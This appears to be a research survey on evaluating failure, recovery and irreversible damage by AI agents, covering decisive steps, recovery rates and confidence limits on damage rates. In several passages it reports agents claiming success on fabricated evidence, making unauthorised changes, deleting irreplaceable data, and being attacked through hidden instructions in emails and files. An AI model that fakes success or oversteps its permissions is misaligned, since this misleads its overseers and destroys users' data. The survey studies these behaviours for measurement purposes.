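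The newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator who read 40 of the runs marked a mistake in only 1 of 10 successful runs, but named the decisive step in just 2 of 30 failures. At 5 of the 10 labelled steps that the researchers tested, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen.

These errors would matter to anyone using the labels to decide when to give up on a run. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting from scratch whenever a judge flagged a mistake would lower the success rate on these tasks by 3 to 8 points. They estimated that restarting at a step chosen from the measured curves would raise it by 13 points, assuming this never interrupted a run that was going to succeed.

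### Annotation by reading

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues analyzed runs by reading them, which let them cover far more. They studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, in three harnesses, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then checked each run and settled every label. The annotations mark three steps.

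| What the annotators marked | Median step |
|---|---|
| The decisive error, which led to the failure | 7 |
| Loss of recoverability, after which they saw no recovery | About 12 |
| The first visible sign that something was wrong | About 16 |

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came in the first third. After that error, agents had a median of only one step to recover. In 39% of runs they had none, while in 239 runs they had more than ten. Those long gaps explain why the median step of the decisive error and the median step after which a run cannot be rescued differ by five.

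Zhao and colleagues' "decisive error" differs from Shen and colleagues' decisive step. Annotators chose the error by reading the text with hindsight, and nobody tested how often the agent would have recovered from it. Likewise, when Zhao and colleagues report a loss of recoverability, it means only that they observed no repair.

In one of their examples, an agent had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent carried on in the wrong folder. The annotators marked the run as unrecoverable from step 6. The first visible sign of the problem came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Yet the environment still allowed a repair at step 6, and even at step 23 the agent could have moved the finished pages into the right folder. Restarts from step 6 might have shown a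 good chance of success.

The position of the critical error also varies with the task. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the critical error in 486 failed runs of customer service and programming tasks, and it often fell in the middle or later part of the run. They attribute this to agents gathering information from a user or a code repository before making any important decision. The method may also contribute, because annotators tend to notice a wrong idea when the agent acts on it, whereas restarting the run can reveal it when the agent adopts it.

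### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues used a simpler measure of recovery. Annotators marked the first mistake in a run, and the agent counted as having recovered if the run still passed its check. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with a mistake. The rate was 72% in programming and 19% in command-line work, which the paper calls "computer use".

The overall recovery rate is a poor guide to either kind of run because it depends on the mix. Command-line runs made up 829 of the 1,122, and an even mix of the two kinds would have given about 45%. The rate also leaves out the 588 failed runs (43% of all failures) in which annotators found no single mistake to blame. Counting those as failures to recover would lower the rate to 20%.

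Rahman and colleagues explain the gap between programming and command-line work by feedback. In programming, a failing test can reveal an error that the agent's own reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the fix. Agents doing command-line work noticed their mistakes more often but had less to guide a repair. Within each kind of work, noticing the mistake changed the recovery rate by no more than two points. (Pooling the two kinds makes it look as though noticing a mistake hurts, because most of the noticing happened in command-line work, where recovery was rare anyway.)

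Feedback may not be the whole explanation. The paper's counts imply that programming agents passed about 77% of the runs in which annotators found no mistake, only slightly more than the 72% they passed when annotators found one. In command-line work, the figures were about 50% and 19%. Many of the programming mistakes may have been mild, which would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that an agent's chance of success often doesn't fall at a labelled mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery results as "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

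The share of successful runs that contain a mistake depends on how a mistake is defined, even on the same benchmark. Zhao and colleagues counted any observable error and found that 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs had recovered from at least one. Rahman and colleagues, who used several of the same models on Terminal-Bench, counted only decisions that were wrong given the available evidence and led away from a solution. They found such a decision in only 23% of successful runs.

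Qi and colleagues examined 331 errors in 50 failed runs, leaving out the one critical error in each run, and found that the agents later repaired 62% of them. An agent can therefore recover from most of its errors and still fail. Repairs tend to be quick. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a median of two steps for each model it tested.

### The agent, the budget and the history

A point of no return found by restarting a run applies only to the agent that was restarted. A stronger model that took over the Matplotlib run at step 6 might have questioned the wrong idea and fixed the bug. Shen and colleagues repeated their study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of attempts, while the main model solved 68%. The smaller model's decisive steps came just as early, at a median of 27% of the way through a run, but they were harder to interpret because it often ran out of steps.

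The number of steps left affects $V$ directly. The main agent used up the remaining budget in 31% of its continuations, and the smaller model did so in 58%. The researchers reran ten of the main agent's curves with the full 100 steps available after every restart. The decisive step moved later in four runs, including two where it moved to the last step, and it never moved earlier. Some runs that had seemed beyond rescue had therefore only been short of steps, so an evaluator who publishes a point of no return should state the budget beside it.

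An agent's chance of rescuing a run also depends on the history it reads, even when the environment is the same. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) resumed agents from identical states with identical budgets, but inserted extra turns into the history they read. Failed calls and their error messages lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text of the same length. An evaluator who restores only the files and gives the agent a clean summary of the work so far will therefore overestimate its chance of rescuing the original run.

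Where an error message appears can affect what an agent does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) kept the message's content fixed but varied how the model received it, for example inside the tool's result or as a new user message. The right response to a temporary error is to repeat the call. When the message was in the tool's result, five of six small open models did this in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Recovery rates measured in one harness may therefore not hold in another that presents errors differently.

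### Scoring rules that fix the answer in advance

The recovery rates above depend on whether a run eventually passed its task or on what annotators saw. Some benchmarks instead compare each call with a fixed correct sequence. Under that rule, an agent may be unable to recover no matter what it does.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, ran into this problem while trying to measure how errors spread. Their tasks were chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool turned one number into another using a formula the agent couldn't see, and the agent had to choose the next tool based on whether the number was odd or even.

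Suppose the correct tool turns 12 into 41, but the agent chooses another tool and gets 30. Every later call in the correct sequence contains a number derived from 41, which the agent has never seen. Even if the agent applies the odd-or-even rule correctly to 30 and every result after it, each call will still count as wrong.

In all 580 cases where another step followed such a wrong step, the agent was still off the correct sequence. Luck alone would have produced about 0.006 returns to it. An agent that corrected itself a fifth of the time would also have scored zero, so the result gives no information about recovery. When the researchers fitted their model anyway, standard statistical software gave no warning of this and returned precise-looking estimates of 0.92 and 0.73 for a quantity that the scoring rule had fixed at 1.

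To fix this, they count a call as correct if it is right for the number the agent actually has, even if an earlier error made that number wrong. They rescored the saved outputs this way, without rerunning any model. Under exact matching, an earlier error had seemed to eliminate all of an agent's later accuracy. Under the new rule, it reduced later accuracy by 15% for one model and 32% for another, though the margins of error were wide (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%).

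However, the new rule measures whether the agent continues sensibly from where it is, not whether it recovers to reach the goal. An agent that opened the wrong customer's account and then handled that account flawlessly would still score well.

Tests that check only the final state can have the same problem. For example, a strict comparison with the goal database would reject a rebooked flight because its reservation number is new. Before publishing a recovery rate, an evaluator should script a run that includes a mistake and its repair, and confirm that the scoring rule gives the run credit.

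### Mutating calls and failed tasks

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that mutating calls matter most on τ-bench, although reading steps often decide coding runs. They compared runs with successful reference runs of the same tasks. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer mutating calls it made than the reference, and did the same for other calls. They then estimated how much each extra or missing call reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

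| Model and tasks | Cut in odds per mutating call | Cut in odds per other call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |

Cutting the odds of success by a given percentage doesn't cut the chance of success by the same percentage. An agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% leaves 0.16 to 1, or a chance of about 14%. Cutting them by 19% leaves a chance of about 76%.

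The contrast is striking because mutating calls made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. But much of it comes from τ-bench's scoring rule, since only mutating calls can change the database that the benchmark checks. One mutating call too many or too few will usually leave a mismatch, while an extra lookup can't cause one directly. The regression result therefore partly reflects how τ-bench defines success.

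This also removes the apparent conflict with the coding runs. An agent may misread a fare rule during a lookup and cancel the wrong booking three calls later. Restarts would place the loss at the lookup, if the agent formed the wrong idea there, whereas Cuadron and colleagues would count the cancellation.

Their result supports checking mutating calls before they run, because that is the last chance to stop a mistaken decision from changing anything. Their safeguard asks the user to confirm each mutating call, reminds the model of the rules beforehand and removes stale text from the conversation. With it, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose in relative terms by 28% on the airline tasks and 11% on the retail tasks.

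A deviation in mutating calls does not always mean damage, because the count treats a missing call like an extra one. An agent that gives up without cancelling anything deviates as much as one that cancels a second booking by mistake.

### A lost task is not evidence of harm

An agent that passes its point of no return will probably not finish its task, but it has not necessarily harmed anything. In 23 of Shen and colleagues' 47 runs, the agent passed that point before it had edited any of the project's files.

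Damage can even raise the chance of success. In the solved run where an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, $V$ would probably have risen at the deletion. An evaluator who looked for harm only in drops in $V$ would miss it.

The user's goal can sometimes still be met after a run is lost. Shen and colleagues picked 30 of the failed runs in which a fresh start looked better than continuing, and restarted the agent from the beginning with only the remaining steps. It succeeded in 39% of these new attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. Restarting is possible only where the agent can begin again from a clean copy.

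A run that can no longer be rescued may still become more harmful, because agents seldom stop at that point. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 82% of agents kept working after the annotators judged recovery impossible, often by repairing the wrong thing or repeating an approach that had already failed. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success on fabricated evidence, and most of that fabrication began when the run became unrecoverable or later. If an agent has tools that can delete files or send messages, each extra step could do more damage.

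Stopping a run once it becomes unrecoverable would be sensible, but it is difficult to do in time. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the beginnings of runs as recoverable or unrecoverable. Its "unrecoverable" labels were correct 82% of the time. But it detected at most 29% of the runs that were already unrecoverable, even when it was given the task's requirements, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable.

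## Estimating and reporting the rate

The number of damaging runs depends partly on luck, because an agent can delete the wrong record in one attempt at a task and leave it alone in the next. Evaluators want to know the share of runs that would do damage if the agent repeated the tasks indefinitely. A finite number of runs gives only a range of plausible values for that share, and the range is wide relative to the share when damage is rare.

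### What one clean run shows

Khurdi tested models on simulated business databases, running each model at least eight times on each of 20 tasks. No model did damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 damaging runs in 16. A single run of each model on each task could therefore have missed some of the dangerous combinations.

A single run would often have missed the damage. Khurdi took every pair of model and task that produced damage at least once and calculated the chance that a single run of it would be clean. The average was 80% over 13 pairs for the four models he had used while developing the tasks, and 57.5% over five pairs for three held-out models. Khurdi calls the second average underpowered because he had decided in advance that he needed at least eight pairs. It falls to 49.4% if pairs with more damaging runs get more weight.

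The 80% figure probably underestimates how often a single run misses a risk. A development pair was included in the average only if at least one of its eight runs did damage, so the chance that one of those runs would miss the risk could not exceed seven in eight. A pair with a true damage rate of 2% would do no damage in eight runs about 85% of the time, and would then be left out of the average. Khurdi also designed 16 of the 20 tasks to cause damage in some runs and not in others, so his results don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

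Small samples can mislead in either direction. Qwen3-32B did damage in 3 of 8 runs of the change-request task at first, and in 1 of 16 when Khurdi tested it again. On a task that involved reassigning support cases, the same model went from 1 of 8 runs to 8 of 16. Chance alone could explain either change.

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage only on the change-request task, in 5 of 32 runs. If its true rate on that task is 5 in 32, another evaluator who runs the task $k$ times has a $(27/32)^k$ chance of seeing no damage.

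| Runs in the audit | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 18 | 4.7% |

The evaluator needs about 18 further runs for the chance of seeing no failures to fall below 5%. An audit of four runs would find none more often than not.

### Putting limits on the rate

The figure of 18 assumes that 5 in 32 is the true rate. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For $x$ damaging runs in $n$, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate $p_U$ that solves

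$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which an evaluator would see $x$ or fewer damaging runs only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which the evaluator would see $x$ or more only 2.5% of the time. For 5 damaging runs in 32, the interval is 5.3% to 32.8%. The number of runs needed to bring the chance of a clean audit below 5% could therefore be as low as 8 or as high as 56.

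When every run is clean, only the upper limit is of interest. An agent with damage rate $p$ produces $n$ clean runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% limit of

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the damage rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, $3/n$ is a good approximation. Fourteen of the tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did no damage had only eight runs each, so its damage rate on any one of them could still be substantial. (Khurdi's tables give 37% for eight clean runs instead of 31%, because he uses two-sided intervals. An evaluator should state which kind a limit comes from.)

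The same formula shows how far Khurdi's main finding generalizes. None of the five damage-producing pairs from the held-out models did damage every time. With $n=5$, the upper limit is 45%, so nearly half of all such pairs could do damage every time. Khurdi therefore claims only that no task in his own set failed every time.

A clean result distinguishes between high harm rates better than between low ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for tests in which each trial is a single prompt, and the calculation applies equally well to independent runs. A result of 520 clean trials is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 trials 59% of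 the time.

Each failure raises the number of runs an evaluator needs. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that showing with 90% confidence that a simulated robot's failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do. An evaluator has to choose one of these run counts, and the number of failures it allows, before starting. One who planned 45 runs, saw a failure and then extended the test to 77 would give a bad agent two chances to pass. If the agent's true failure rate were exactly 5%, its chance of passing would rise from 10% to nearly 15%.

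Someone who will use an agent repeatedly may also want to know the chance that $k$ runs of a task all avoid damage, which Khurdi calls safe^k. The estimate uses the formula for pass^k, but counts runs without damage instead of successful runs. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the change-request task, safe^4 is 0.49 and safe^8 is 0.21. An agent that does nothing has a safe^k of 1, so Khurdi always reports pass^k alongside it.

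### Runs of the same task are alike

Running one task a thousand times gives a precise estimate of the damage rate for that task but almost no information about other tasks. Most evaluators want to generalise to new tasks, and for that purpose confidence intervals that treat every run as an independent sample are too narrow.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 office tasks and found an intraclass correlation of 0.48, meaning that differences between tasks accounted for about half the variation in scores. Khurdi found a correlation of 0.21 for damage, over 100 pairs of model and task. Evaluators can't assume that either figure applies to their own tests because, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, the correlation depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how consistently the agent behaves.

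A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. With Khurdi's $\rho$ of 0.21, ten runs on each of 100 tasks give about as much information as 350 independent runs, while two runs on each of 500 tasks give about as much as 830. Once an evaluator has enough repeats to see how an agent varies, adding tasks is usually a better use of the budget than adding repeats.

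Resampling by task gives an interval without a formula for the correlation between runs of the same task. A computer draws tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps all the runs of each task it draws and calculates the damage rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples and draws whole tasks because attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. When a test covers several models, each pair of model and task can be resampled as a unit, as in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026).

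Resampling can't give a useful interval when no run did damage, because every resample is also clean and the interval is zero to zero. An evaluator can instead report two upper limits. For 100 tasks run ten times each without damage, the upper limit is 0.3% if all 1,000 runs are independent, and 3.0% if the ten runs of a task always turn out the same way, since that leaves only 100 independent results. The limit for new tasks of the same kind lies between the two.

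### Runs that end in an error

Some runs stop because a connection drops, a service refuses further requests or the model returns unreadable output. Excluding these runs can change the damage rate a great deal. Mistral Small 24B did damage in 10 of its 16 runs of the case-reassignment task (62.5%). Nine of the 16 runs ended in errors, all after the agent had made unauthorised changes. Excluding those nine would lower the rate to one in seven (14%).

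Khurdi's rule keeps every run in the denominator, including those that end in an error. If a run did damage before the error, it counts as damaging. If it did none, it counts as clean in the main rate, but he also publishes an upper figure that counts it as damaging. DeepSeek V3.2 did no recorded damage in 16 runs of the same task, but six of them ended in errors, so its rate lies between zero and 37.5%. The main rate alone would not distinguish this result from 16 completed clean runs.

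Khurdi had also planned to discard and repeat any set of runs in which more than 20% ended in errors. Three sets exceeded that limit, but he kept them all and discloses this, along with its effect on his results. Dropping the Mistral set would have raised the held-out chance of missing damage from 57.5% to 62.5%, so keeping it weakened his argument.

Technical errors can also look like misbehaviour. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), language models ran four companies in a simulated supply chain. When a call to a model failed, the first version of the program recorded an order of zero and logged a rule violation. In the reported results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had seven failed calls and one real violation in 288 decisions, while GLM 5.3 Flash had no failed calls and seven real violations. Counting failed calls as violations would have made DeepSeek look slightly worse than GLM, with eight violations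 to seven.

Whether a failed call reflects on the agent's reliability also depends on its cause. Some of the failed calls in Amar's first round came from a limit on requests per minute, which is unrelated to the model's behavior. DeepSeek's last seven failed calls occurred because the model used its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning and never answered. A user would run into that problem too, so it belongs in an account of the agent's reliability. Amar now records failed calls and their causes separately from decisions.

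When a test measures irreversible damage, errors more often make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that has lost its connection can't delete anything else. An evaluator who sees many errored runs and few damaging ones should repeat the test under better conditions before drawing a conclusion.

Results can differ between runs even when no calls fail. Amar ran two sets of games with GPT-6 Luna, using the same settings and customer demand, and no calls failed in either. The measure of how erratic one company's orders were still differed by a factor of 17 between the two sets, because small differences in early orders grew as they passed along the supply chain. Repeated runs are therefore necessary even when the environment's random seed is fixed.

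### Severity and volume

A damage rate counts a run that lost one file the same as a run that lost thousands. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues combine frequency with severity. Suppose the agent breaks at least one rule in $M$ of its $N$ runs. Each of those $M$ runs gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If $\bar{w}$ is the average of these weights,

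$$S_{\text{comp}}=1-\frac{M}{N},\qquad S_{\text{harm}}=1-\bar{w},$$

$$R_{\text{saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

The first score, compliance, is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. The second score falls as the average violation gets more severe. The product in the last line is the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which is the classical definition of risk.

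Rabanser and colleagues average scores for consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score but leave safety out. Serious violations are rare, so an average would hide them. For example, an agent that behaves safely in 99% of runs and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower it by only 0.0025. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

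That argument also applies to the safety score. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The harm score has a different weakness because it is averaged only over runs with violations. Suppose an agent commits four low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 runs, and an update removes the four low-severity ones. Its harm score drops from 0.6 to zero, although the agent now does less harm. The safety score correctly rises from 0.98 to 0.99. An evaluator who publishes the harm score therefore needs to publish compliance with it.

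Khurdi, like Rabanser and colleagues, rates a run by its worst single event, so the run with 189 wrongly reassigned cases got his lowest severity rating. He decided against adding a term for volume because he had no defensible way to weigh many small harms against one large one. Simple addition would not solve the problem, because the weights above would give 189 low-severity changes a total of 47, making the run 47 times as bad as one that deleted an important record.

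*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* uses a Blast Radius Score that combines the sensitivity of the affected data, the type of action, how far the effects spread and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded against two agents at the same rate, 20%, but the agents' scores differed by a factor of 89, so the success rate alone didn't show how much the attacks' effects differed. That factor depends on how the score weights its four parts, so it doesn't mean that one agent caused 89 times the financial loss. If each agent faced each scenario once, it is also based on only 16 successful attacks per agent.

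*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades runs on a seven-level scale, from no harm to a chain of increasingly harmful actions. The test hid malicious instructions in the emails and files an agent read. A defence that marked such text as untrusted reduced the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs in the top two levels rose from one to three. With about 50 runs in each condition, that increase could easily be due to chance. The levels would need a different order to measure irreversible failure, because the scale ranks any effect on another person above a permanent loss that affects only the user. For example, it counts a calendar invitation to a stranger as worse than the deletion of the user's only copy of a file.

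Any single score depends on weights like these, so it is safer to publish how many files, records, messages or dollars each damaging run affected, along with the median and maximum for each. Readers can then apply their own weights.

### Many agents and one trigger

When a company runs many copies of the same agent, adding up their damage rates gives the correct average number of damaging runs, but not the chance that many copies do damage on the same day. Suppose 50 copies each have a 1% chance of doing damage on a given day. The average is half a damaging run per day, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, there is a 39% chance that at least one does damage, but less than one chance in ten billion that ten or more do. If all 50 respond to the same event in the same way, there is a 1% chance that they all do damage at once, and otherwise none do.

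Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a harder case, in which no individual run does anything wrong. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 a day in money it couldn't recover. An alert about rising prices gave every agent a good reason to buy at the same time. Each purchase passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 simulations, by a factor of 2.4 on average. It stayed within the limit with ten agents and exceeded it by a factor of 48 with 1,000.

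An evaluator who tested these agents one at a time would record a damage rate of zero for each and so estimate zero for all 50. The harm appears only in their combined purchases, so the evaluator has to test the agents together and compare the total with the company's limit.

The researchers' remedy is a shared budget. Before each purchase, a program deducts a cautious estimate of the company's possible loss from the budget, and it refuses the purchase if the budget would run out. This kept every simulation within the limit. But adding up these estimates assumes that the losses are independent. When the same event also made orders harder to cancel, lowering the average share of money recovered from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of simulations even though the budget still appeared sufficient.

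Some evidence suggests that real agents react alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two benchmarks. On τ-bench, the task largely determined the kind of outside effect, such as a refund or a deletion, regardless of the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, an average of 84% of the runs that encountered the same hidden instruction produced the same kind of effect. The categories were broad, so some of that agreement may come from the users' own requests.

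When damage has a shared cause, the trigger is a better unit to count than the run, because fifty agents that all respond safely to one price alert provide close to one observation.

### A report on two agents

Published rates often lack the counts behind them. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. The numerator and denominator also have to count the same unit. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out how often a response was harmful.

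Suppose an evaluator compares two agents, X and Y, on the same 50 tasks with ten runs each. The report first has to state the conditions that apply to both agents.

| What to state | In this example |
|---|---|
| What counts | Unwanted changes that the agent could not reverse with its own tools and permissions, with a list of the backups it could reach |
| Tasks | 50 file and database tasks, each with something irreplaceable within reach, half of them with ambiguous instructions |
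| Denominator | All runs, including those that ended in errors |
| Detection | State comparison, plus a check of the log for messages and payments |
| Setup | Versions of the model and harness, provider, sampling settings, permissions and test dates |
| Number of runs | Ten per task, fixed in advance |
| Not tested | Lost tasks, and several agents responding to one trigger |

The results for each agent follow.

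| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging runs | 12 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Damage rate | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Exact 95% interval, treating runs as independent | 1.2% to 4.2% | 1.2% to 4.2% |
| 95% interval from resampling tasks | 1.2% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 4.8% |
| Tasks with any damage | 12 | 4 |
| safe^5, averaged over tasks | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Runs that ended in an error without damage | 5 | 40 |
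| Damage rate if those runs count as damaging | 3.4% | 10.4% |
| Task success rate | 84% | 71% |
| Success without damage | 82% | 70% |
| Files or records lost in a damaging run, median | 1 | 30 |
| Largest loss in one run | 4 | 2,600 |

Agents X and Y have the same damage rate but pose different problems. Agent X did damage once on each of 12 tasks, so a user could encounter it on almost any task, but each loss was small. Agent Y did damage three times on each of four tasks. Because its damage came from so few tasks, resampling gives a wider range for its rate, and the rate on a new set of tasks is harder to predict.

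A user with good backups would probably choose X, which finishes more work and loses little when it fails. Y's largest loss and its 40 errored runs would worry most users. The evaluator should find out what caused those errors and repeat the runs before anyone relies on Y's 2.4%.

Even if the two rates had differed, 500 runs each might not have been enough to show it. The usual formula for the number of independent runs per agent is

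$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

which gives an 80% chance of detecting that one agent's rate is lower, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Distinguishing 2.4% from 1.2% takes about 1,500 runs per agent, and distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,700. Runs of the same task are alike, so the real numbers are likely to be higher, although giving both agents the same tasks recovers some of the loss.

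The company might decide to use Y but keep it away from the four tasks on which it did damage. The formula would give an upper limit of 0.65% on Y's damage rate from the 460 clean runs on the other 46 tasks, but that limit would be invalid because the evaluator would have picked those tasks for being clean. To get a valid limit, the evaluator has to first describe the kind of task being excluded, then run Y on new tasks of the remaining kinds.
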